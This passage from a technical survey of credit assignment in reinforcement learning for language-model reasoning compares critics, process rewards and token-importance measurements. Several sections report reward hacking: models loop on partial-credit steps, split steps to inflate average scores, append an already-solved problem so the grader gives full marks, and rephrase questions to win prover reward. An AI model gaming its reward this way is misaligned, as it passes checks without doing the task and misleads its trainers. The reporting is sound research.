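None of these methods beat the untrained model on the kind of problem that Qwen trained on, and the large gains are in physics and common sense. This is a strange pattern for a method that is supposed to teach better reasoning. Samanta and colleagues call it generalization, but training could also have made the model better at working in the required step-by-step format or at giving its answer in the right form. Some of the standard deviations are also very large for three runs.

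The coding experiment is more convincing. OLMo trained on 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench. Some of each problem's tests provided the reward, and the rest were held back for evaluation. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO, and it matched their pass rates 2 to 3 times faster. Because the evaluation used the same problems as training, it measures how quickly the model learned to solve them, not how well it would do on new ones.

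Both reset methods and GRPO had a budget of eight samples per problem. In the coding run, SRPO used 1.08 times as many tokens as GRPO, and RRPO 1.23 times, which is much closer to equal sampling than VinePPO came. These counts cover only the two groups, so they appear to leave out the failed response that the trainer set aside. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO because the second group has to wait for the first. If "2 to 3 times faster" refers to training steps, the speedup in training time is closer to 1.3 to 2 times.

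SRPO and RRPO differ only in where they restart, so most of SRPO's lead over RRPO must come from choosing a better point. The model isn't very good at choosing that point yet. Samanta and colleagues compared its choices in the coding run with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic. About half of the resets went to a point before the mistake Claude identified, and the rest went to a point after it.

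A reset that goes back too far makes the model rewrite some correct steps, which wastes tokens and spreads the credit over more text. If the reset doesn't go back far enough, the mistake stays in the prefix, and the model has to notice and repair it in every continuation. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the prefix was clean and in 16.3% when it contained the mistake. Some of that gap may be due to problem difficulty, since a model probably finds its mistakes more easily on problems it nearly solved.

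Even with a clean prefix, all four continuations usually failed. During the coding run, 65% to 88% of the reset groups had identical rewards, which gave the model nothing to learn from, compared with 31% to 66% of the ordinary groups. Such groups became less common as the model improved and the share of successful continuations rose from 3.9% at the first training step to 12.5% at the eleventh.

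## Training experiments that score partial reasoning

Sampling continuations is a slow way to evaluate a partial response. An alternative is to train a network to evaluate it, either a critic, which estimates values, or a process reward model, which scores steps. Either one can supply the step-by-step credit that an outcome reward lacks if its scores are accurate, but on long traces the scores have often been inaccurate.

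### What a critic has to predict

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, by Manvi, Hong and colleagues at UC Berkeley, distinguishes two things a critic has to infer from a partial trace: the correct answer and what the model is likely to do next. Suppose a trace has reduced a problem to $x = 12$ or $x = -3$, and only 12 satisfies the original equation. Even if a critic can do the algebra, it can't tell how promising the trace is without knowing how often this model checks both roots.

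The training data gives the critic little information. If a 5,000-token response earns a 1, the usual training target is 1 after every token, including those right after a mistake that the model later fixed. These targets are correct on average, because a prefix's true value is the mean outcome of the responses that continue from it. But responses to the same prompt soon diverge, so the data normally contains only one outcome per prefix, and the critic has to generalize from different texts. It can remove much of its error just by learning how hard each problem is and predicting roughly the corresponding success rate throughout the response.

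Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that PPO's critics give partial responses scores close to the average reward for the problem. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained a critic on its responses, and compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 intermediate points with the average result of 20 continuations from each point. On problems the critic had not seen, its mean error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 when the average reward of 40 responses to the problem was used as the prediction. Part of both errors comes from noise in the 20-continuation averages, but the critic's predictions also clustered tightly around the problem average.

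Numca, one of the paper's two methods, is a crude rule that did better, with an error of 0.136, and it needs no training. It averages the rewards of all responses that have so far produced the same numbers, such as the same intermediate sums. The other attempts at a problem therefore contain information about partial responses that an ordinary critic fails to learn. On science questions, which contain fewer useful numbers, Numca was no better than the problem average.

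Credit assignment also requires the critic to predict how value changes over the course of a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value at nine points in each response from 128 continuations per point, then checked whether a PPO critic predicted the direction of change between neighboring points. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

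### Repairing PPO for long traces

An inaccurate critic can make training collapse, not just add noise. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied standard PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its responses quickly became much shorter, and its AIME accuracy ended at 5.6%.

The ByteDance researchers blame two common practices. The first is initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so its scores rise as a response nears completion, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. GAE treats each rise as a better result than expected. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages, which favored short responses.

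The second practice is training the critic with $\lambda = 0.95$. On a long trace, the targets for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's own predictions and almost not at all on the real outcome.

The repaired algorithm, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy. It then sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns the value of every prefix from the real outcome, and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. The table shows AIME accuracy with responses limited to an 8K context.

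| Method | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 1$ | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.99$ | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.95$ | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 0.9$ | 34.3% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, and VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. It beat GRPO only when the policy's advantages relied on the critic's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues found the reverse in their 2024 sweep of $\lambda$ on short replies. With a 16K context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%.

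Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 30.1% with 100 steps of critic pretraining, 20.6% with 50, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that longer pretraining overfits.

They also argue that using any value function to compute the policy's advantages adds no bias, but their algebra shows this only for the value they subtract at the current token. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate also contains the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias the update. VC-PPO worked because its critic was good enough, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

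*VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, keeps both repairs and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in GAE add up to 5% of the response's length, so each token's credit depends mainly on the next 50 tokens in the shorter response and the next 500 in the longer one. With the fixed value of 0.95, it depends mainly on about the next 20 tokens, whatever the length. Even under the new rule, the outcome has a direct weight of under 1% for any token before the last quarter of the response, so VAPO still relies heavily on its critic.

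VAPO scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, and three repeated runs peaked at 60% to 61%. DAPO had reached 50% from the same Qwen2.5 32B base model without a critic, and DeepSeek's run with GRPO had reached 47%. The ablations help estimate how much of VAPO's lead might come from its critic.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33% |
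| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Without averaging the loss over all tokens | 53% |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |

The last four changes do not involve the critic. DAPO already had three of them (the higher clipping limit, the token averaging and the repeated sampling) but lacked the extra imitation. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between VAPO without imitation, at 54%, and DAPO, at 50%. This suggests that the critic accounts for about 4 points of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, though the components may interact. The critic also needed all three of its repairs, since removing any one left VAPO below DAPO.

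Wang and colleagues later ran VAPO as a baseline on smaller models, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. On Qwen3-4B-Base, VAPO averaged 32.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. On the 8B model, all three averaged between 37.5% and 38.5%. PPO didn't collapse in these runs, so VAPO had fewer problems to correct.

### A critic that reads other attempts

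In-Context Value Learning (ICVL), the Berkeley method from November 2026, gives the critic other complete attempts by the same model at the same problem, each labeled as correct or incorrect, before the critic predicts the value of a partial response. The critic can use their average reward to estimate how often the model succeeds from the prompt, and their contents to identify which approaches lead to the right answer and what the model usually does after each one. The policy never sees the other attempts.

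The critic must not be given the rest of the response it is scoring, or that response's reward. A baseline can't depend on the next token, and a critic given the reward can output it as its value. $R - V$ is then zero at every token, so the policy learns nothing. Manvi and colleagues confirmed that a critic with this information reached zero training loss but produced useless values.

They trained the critic from Qwen3-1.7B on 32 attempts per problem. Its loss on competition problems fell roughly in proportion to $k^{-0.16}$, where $k$ is the number of attempts it reads, so doubling the attempts cut the loss by about 10%. Giving the critic the correct answer helped much less. When they trained critics to reproduce the full critic's values, the correlation on new traces was 0.57 with no extra information and 0.70 with the answer. The ordinary critic apparently lacked mainly information about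 the model's behavior.

To measure accuracy, they took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 responses and estimated the true value at each point from eight continuations. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| ICVL | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

An ordinary critic does surprisingly badly in the middle. Always guessing 0.5 can't give a squared error above 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse than a constant guess on these 48 or so points. The reference is noisy because it is estimated from eight continuations, but that noise affects both rows.

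In the short policy experiment, each method trained the policy on 1,024 responses. For PPO, each response came from a different problem that the model solved only some of the time. The researchers computed the critic's values once and kept them fixed.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.48% | 72.35% | 45.55% | 80.89% |
| GRPO | 18.96% | 79.60% | 58.05% | 84.95% |
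| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.29% | 78.90% | 55.08% | 83.76% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.46% | 71.50% | 47.81% | 80.38% |
| PPO, ICVL critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.56% | 79.75% | 57.42% | 83.53% |
| PPO, ICVL critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.27% | 84.65% | 70.31% | 86.85% |

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 makes the policy rely entirely on the critic. With the ordinary critic, this erased most of the gain from training. With the ICVL critic, the policy beat GRPO by 10.3 points on AIME 2025 and 12.3 on AMC 2023. Moonshot had suggested in its Kimi k1.5 report that penalizing mistakes this directly might stop a model from learning to recover from them. These results show no sign of that, although one short round of training is a weak test.

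Manvi and colleagues attribute the poor result at $\lambda = 0.99$ to this setting mostly using the outcome and discarding the critic's detail, but that is true only near the end of a trace. The outcome's weight falls below 1% for tokens more than about 460 from the end, so on a longer trace both settings rely mainly on the critic. The higher setting spreads each change in value over roughly the 100 tokens before it. This would smooth out the errors of a poor critic and blur the credit from a good one, which also fits the results.

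The comparison with GRPO counts only the responses used to train the policy. It leaves out the critic's earlier training data, which consisted of 32 scored attempts at every problem in a much larger dataset. Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates correct responses, also had access to all of that data and reached only 13.02% on AIME 2025, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the experiment doesn't show what GRPO would achieve with the same total number of scored responses.

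The evidence also comes from only one 1.7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards. The researchers haven't tested whether the critic can keep up as the policy changes over a longer run. Reading so many attempts also takes a lot of memory, since 32 of them at the 32,000-token limit would come to about a million tokens.

### Adding up evidence

TPPO, from October 2026, improves the critic without giving it any more information. It uses a consequence of Bayes' rule for pass-or-fail rewards. Let $\text{logit}\,V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, the log-odds of success. Then each new token changes the log-odds by

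$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t,\ R=1)}{P(y_t \mid s_t,\ R=0)}$$

If a token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, it doubles the odds of success. This raises a value of 0.5 to 0.67, but it raises a value of 0.9, where the odds are 9 to 1, only to 0.95.

An ordinary critic predicts the value at each prefix separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability. It still trains only on final outcomes. SPPO, a 2026 method, treats the whole response as a single action and uses one predicted value for it. The table gives average accuracy on the seven mathematics benchmarks.

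| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

The first three rows have similar scores, as expected if an ordinary critic predicts little more than the problem's average. TPPO made large gains over PPO, of 7.0 and 8.4 points, and also improved results on arithmetic puzzles and coding.

It is less clear that TPPO succeeds by tracking individual steps. In a controlled test with a fixed policy, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The gap was larger during training but still modest, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints.

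Wang and colleagues also report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with those from sampled continuations 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did. This comparison used $\lambda = 1$, where the advantage is $R - V$. When the reward is 0 or 1, any critic that stays between 0 and 1 gets this sign right. TPPO's critic always stays in that range, which an ordinary critic may not, so the improvement may be weak evidence about steps. An ordinary critic restricted to the same range did better than standard PPO but still trained a worse policy than TPPO, so adding up the token scores evidently helps in some way. TPPO also outperformed PPO when the policy used $\lambda = 0.95$, and when it used $\lambda = 0$ with segments instead of tokens.

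Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, use the same log-odds rule without training a critic. They score each token twice with the same model, once normally and once with the correct answer $y^*$ added to the prompt. The difference in log-probability,

$$e_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

serves as the token's evidence. OPPO starts from the group's success rate and adds up the evidence to get a running value. The change in that value at each token is, for small changes, about $V(1-V)\,e_t$. A token therefore gets the most credit while the outcome is uncertain and very little once the running value is near 0 or 1.

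OPPO uses the token's probability among all responses as the second term of $e_t$, but it should use the probability among failed responses. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.4 in successful continuations and 0.2 in failed ones, and the value is 0.5. The exact rule divides 0.4 by 0.2 and raises the value to 0.67, while OPPO divides 0.4 by the overall probability of 0.3 and raises the value only to 0.57. Showing the model the answer also differs from selecting responses that succeed, because a token can become more likely just by resembling the answer.

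OPPO limits the damage by giving every token in a correct response positive credit and every token in a wrong one negative credit, so the running value sets only the size of the credit. Without this rule, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%, and the training reward collapsed after about 150 steps. With the rule, accuracy was 49.5%, or 51.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model computed the evidence.

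The sign rule prevents OPPO from penalizing a mistake in a correct response, which removes one of the main benefits of step-level credit. The rule can also bias credit on hard problems. If a good step raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, its exact advantage is +0.2. Under the sign rule, the step receives +0.2 in the 30% of responses that succeed and −0.2 in the other 70%, for an average of −0.08. OPPO later subtracts the group's average credit, which offsets some of this bias.

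### The model as its own teacher

Two other methods from 2026, OPSD and SDPO, give a model extra information and use it to teach the same model without that information. Li and colleagues describe this approach as using each token's evidence $e_t$ directly as its reward, so a token gets a higher reward if knowing the answer would have made the model more likely to write it. The approach needs neither a critic nor a stronger model.

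This goal differs from answering correctly. For responses from the current model, the average of $e_t$ is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the model writes exactly as it would if it had the answer. That is a good target if knowing the answer leads the model to choose better steps, but a poor one if it lets the model skip reasoning it will need at test time, when the answer isn't available.

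Results against GRPO are mixed. In the Berkeley comparison, OPSD scored slightly higher than GRPO on AIME 2025 (19.98% versus 18.96%) but 2 to 5 points lower on the other three benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SDPO beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both models, usually by 1 to 2 points. Full OPPO did better than SDPO, which suggests that the evidence is more useful when the trainer also uses the running value.

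### From human labels to automatic ones

In early work on step rewards in 2022 and 2023, Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues trained models to predict how people would mark the steps of mathematical solutions. Human marks are expensive to collect, and by 2024 other researchers were labeling steps automatically, using the share of continuations sampled from each step that reached the right answer.

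Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that automatic labels at first brought gains of only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards. They also question whether correctness is the right thing to reward, since a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues for judging a process reward model by how well a policy learns from it.

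Small choices in how a trainer uses the scores can change what the model learns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one common formula, in which a step's reward is the logarithm of its predicted probability of being correct. These rewards are never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a 20-step solution scores −1.03 and a 5-step solution scores −0.26, which favors the shorter solution. Adding up the probabilities themselves gives 19 and 4.75, which favors the longer one, and neither total depends on whether the final answer is right.

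### When extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

One form of step reward is safe in principle. In *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, the trainer picks any function $\Phi$ of the text so far and rewards each step for the change in it. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R(x,y) + \Phi(x,y) - \Phi(x)$$

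The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. If $\Phi$ is also the same for every finished response, the shaping cannot change which response is best. The best response also stays the same if $\Phi$ equals the outcome reward at the end, because the total is then $2R(x,y) - \Phi(x)$, which ranks responses in the same order.

The exact value function has this second property, so a model rewarded for changes in value can't earn more by padding its reasoning. Splitting a step that gains 0.3 into two smaller steps still gains 0.3 in total, and repeating a finished step gains nothing if it leaves the chance of success unchanged.

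If a token's credit includes all later rewards, shaping of this kind doesn't change the expected update, apart from a constant factor. The later changes in $\Phi$ cancel, so the shaping only subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from the return, which makes it a baseline.

### Rewards for progress

Setlur and colleagues' method does change the update. They measure progress under a second model, the *prover* $\mu$. Each step earns the change in the prover's chance of finishing correctly, $A^\mu$, and its total credit is

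$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training. A step gets credit for its own progress under the prover but not for progress made later, so the terms no longer cancel. A good step can therefore earn credit even in a response that fails.

The prover has to be a different model from $\pi$. If it were $\pi$ itself, the expected update would be the ordinary one multiplied by $1+\alpha$. The prover also has to be the right strength for the problem. Suppose $\pi$ succeeds 2% of the time after a good step and 0.5% after a bad one, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best succeeds 7.8% and 2.0% of the time, so the difference grows to 5.8 points. On an easier problem, where $\pi$ succeeds 90% and 70% of the time, the same prover nearly always succeeds after either step, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 0.8.

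Dropping the later terms also removes the guarantee. Suppose $\pi$ succeeds 90% of the time after step X and 80% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 20% and 70% of the time. For any $\alpha$ above 0.2, Y gets more combined credit than X, even though $\pi$ succeeds more often after X. The paper's theory accounts for this by requiring that the prover not disagree too much with the model being trained.

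In tests on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and reached the accuracy of outcome rewards in about a sixth as many training iterations. That count excludes the continuations needed to train the progress scorer. The 2B model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models in training soon became stronger than it. Given 16 or 32 attempts with search, models trained this way also solved some problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. This supports the idea that rewarding progress in failed responses helps exploration.

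When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success after it, $Q^\mu$, rather than the change in that chance, $A^\mu$, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restated question, so restating it earned a high reward without any progress. The reward under $A^\mu$ would have been about zero.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

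It is also possible to get token rewards from a model that trains only on whole responses. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes how. The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its score for a response is

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a scale. Training pushes this total up for correct responses and down for wrong ones. Each term of the sum then serves as a token's reward.

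Here, unlike in most cases, fitting the totals also determines the parts, because the probabilities of the next token must add up to 1. If the reference model writes the rest of a response, the product of the remaining ratios $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages exactly 1. The sum up to token $t$ therefore equals $\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\phi/\beta}\big]$, where the expectation is over the reference model's continuations from that point. This sum is a kind of value, but it gives extra weight to the best continuations and describes the reference model instead of the current policy.

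*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) used these token rewards in a method called PRIME. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average reasoning scores by 15.1% over the supervised model. The resulting model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. Both comparisons also reflect the rest of the reinforcement learning, so neither isolates the effect of the token rewards.

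PRIME's token rewards are changes in a potential, but the potential of a finished response is the learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The guarantee holds only while that score ranks responses as the real outcomes do. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model trained on, so PRIME uses the outcomes of each new batch to update the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* credits these updates with reducing reward hacking.

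### How models exploit step rewards

Many step rewards aren't changes in a potential, and models have learned to exploit this, most simply by repeating themselves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that rewrite early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a response that loops without reaching the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to write critiques repeated identical ones late in training, and that its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

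When step scores are averaged instead of summed, a response with more steps doesn't automatically earn more, but a model can still exploit the reward. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one version of the reward included the average step score, and the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. If two of ten steps are wrong, the average is 0.8, and splitting the eight correct steps into 38 raises it to 0.95 without fixing either error. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into one step. In a third case, the model ended its response with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

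PURE, a 2025 method that the survey describes, addresses errors in step scores. If a trainer adds up future step rewards, one step with a mistakenly high score raises the credit of every step before it. PURE uses the lowest future score instead of the sum, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones.

This doesn't make training reliable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's code and settings for its reinforcement learning experiments. When reward hacking ruined a run, the researchers reported the last checkpoint saved before the hacking began. One of the three runs for Qwen2.5-7B failed before saving any checkpoint, even though its reward also included a check of the final answer. Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable for mathematics, where a program can check the answers and detect when accuracy starts to fall. Without such a check, the step scores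 could keep rising while the reasoning got worse, and a developer would have much more trouble knowing when to stop.

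## Measurements of which parts of a trace decide the answer

Step-level credit helps most when a few steps decide the outcome, because a trainer can then concentrate on those steps. Mathematically, the advantages in a trace could reflect either one or two large jumps or thousands of tiny changes, so researchers have measured real traces to find out which occurs. They use three measures of importance, which often give conflicting results.

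### Uncertainty, advantage and replacement

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when the model is split evenly between two tokens. Computing it requires no extra sampling, but it doesn't measure the token's effect on the answer. The advantage of a token or step is how much it changes the chance of success. The *replacement effect* compares the chance of success after what the model wrote with the chance after something different is put in its place.

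Suppose the model takes a step with probability $p$, and its chance of success is $Q_a$ after that step and $Q_{\text{other}}$ on average after the alternatives. The value before the step is $pQ_a + (1-p)Q_{\text{other}}$, so

$$A = (1-p)\,(Q_a - Q_{\text{other}})$$

The second factor is the replacement effect. The table applies the formula to three choices between two options.

| Choice | Probability | Success after it | Success after the other | Entropy | Advantage | Replacement effect |
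|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A routine but necessary calculation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.04 | +0.8 |
| A choice of method | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

High entropy therefore doesn't make a token important. At a low-entropy position, the advantage of the likely token can't be more than $1-p$ in size, where $p$ is its probability, but a rare error there can still decide the answer. If 2,500 tokens in a trace each have a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 92% of traces will contain at least one error.

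### Training on the most uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a coin toss. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". Low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy tokens, which the researchers call "forks", hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others.

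They then trained models with DAPO, using only the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Every token still received the same credit from the outcome.

| Base model | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
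| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

The gain grew with model size. Responses also became longer, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because responses lengthened by 37% for the smallest model, which hardly improved, and by only 24% for the largest. Training the 8B model on only the bottom 80% of tokens worked much worse than training it on all of them.

That last result is weaker evidence of the tokens' importance than it seems. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the gradient that would make it more likely is close to zero. Measured at the network's output scores, the average squared gradient is $1 - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$, which is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.002 when one token has a probability of 0.999. Uniform credit therefore produces most of its update at uncertain tokens, whether or not they matter to the answer. Training should likewise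 change uncertain positions most. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning substantially shifts only a small fraction of next-token distributions, which uniform credit alone could produce.

### Why random subsets are a necessary control

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, discard tokens at random during training without changing the expected gradient. They keep each token with some probability $q$ and multiply its loss by $1/q$, so a token kept half the time counts double when it is kept. This adds noise, because the average squared size of each token's contribution grows by a factor of $1/q$.

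Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B five times with each of four methods. One used a random half of the tokens. Another cut each response at a random point and used only the part before the cut, with more weight on later tokens because they were kept less often. A third used only the first half of each response.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
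| Random half | 76.8% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Random prefix | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| First half only | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |

Training on random prefixes also cut the time per update by 29%, excluding response generation, because the software did not process the discarded endings. Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were less clear. Both random methods scored 7 to 9 points below full training on AIME 2024, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

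Training on a random half of each response's tokens works because that half contains about half of the response's decision points, and over many responses training covers them all. It doesn't work because most tokens are unimportant. So if training on a selected 20% of tokens matches training on all of them, this is evidence that a few tokens are decisive only if a random 20% does worse.

Two groups made that comparison in 2026. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on mathematics and on questions about images, with three runs per setting. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics.

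| Test | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Random 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, five visual benchmarks | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Li and colleagues, four mathematics benchmarks | 34.4 | 34.4 | 33.7 |
| Li and colleagues, AIME only | 5.8 | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Only the first row clearly favors entropy, but in the same experiment, keeping a random 80% of tokens scored 17.4, well below the 20.0 for all tokens. Dropping a random fifth of the tokens should add little noise, so something else may have held back the random runs. In the last row, the high-entropy tokens gave the worst result on the hardest benchmark. A plausible explanation for the visual result is that tokens that depend on the image often have low entropy. The top 20% by entropy included only 59% of the top 20% most affected by blurring the image with noise.

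Researchers also disagree about whether high-entropy tokens are forks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared instead among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. The conflict may be partly due to method, since Wang and colleagues ranked words by their average entropy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks real forks or only uncertainty.

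### How the chance of success changes

Sampling continuations from points in a trace is a more direct way to measure importance, and VinePPO does this during training. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 continuations per point to track the chance of success through traces on AIME 2024. They kept only correct traces, on problems the model didn't always solve. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these traces contained a sharp rise in the chance of success within a short stretch of text, and 5% to 41% contained a sharp drop.

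The Apple researchers conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. Their measurements support this for some traces, but only two of the six models had a sharp rise in the chance of success in more than half of their traces. In up to 20% of correct traces, the chance of success stayed near zero until very late and then jumped, usually because the model guessed. Uniform credit would reinforce all the reasoning before such a guess, even though it didn't help.

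Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined every step of each trace, whether its final answer was right or wrong. They sampled 50 continuations from each step and measured how often the model reached that same answer. A step counted as consequential if it changed this probability by more than 0.1 with 95% confidence. Such steps were fairly rare, and rarer still when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, which produces much longer traces. But on the hardest problems, nearly every response from the models without thinking mode had at least one consequential step.

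For wrong answers, Du and colleagues also checked whether a single step accounted for at least half of the climb toward the final answer. Without thinking mode, this happened in 48% to 56% of responses, while 39% to 46% climbed gradually. With thinking mode, it happened in 24%, while 59% climbed gradually. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that influence is more spread out in the long traces where uniform credit is noisiest. However, it comes from one small thinking model and excludes the 19% of responses with more than 600 steps.

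A gradual climb in the chance of success also includes many steps down, since the average change from any point is zero. If a model solves a problem half the time and its chance of success typically changes by 0.05 per step, a trace needs about 100 such steps for the squared changes to add up to 0.25, the average total for such a problem. A trainer would have to distinguish many small gains from small losses, and each would need hundreds of continuations to measure well.

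Thinking mode also raised the share of responses with a better-than-even chance of success at every step, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer from this that the model has effectively solved the problem before it starts writing. That doesn't follow, because the continuations include all the reasoning still to come. A model that always multiplies correctly has a high chance of success before it starts a long multiplication, but it still has to work through it. Bachmann and colleagues make this point about their own measurements.

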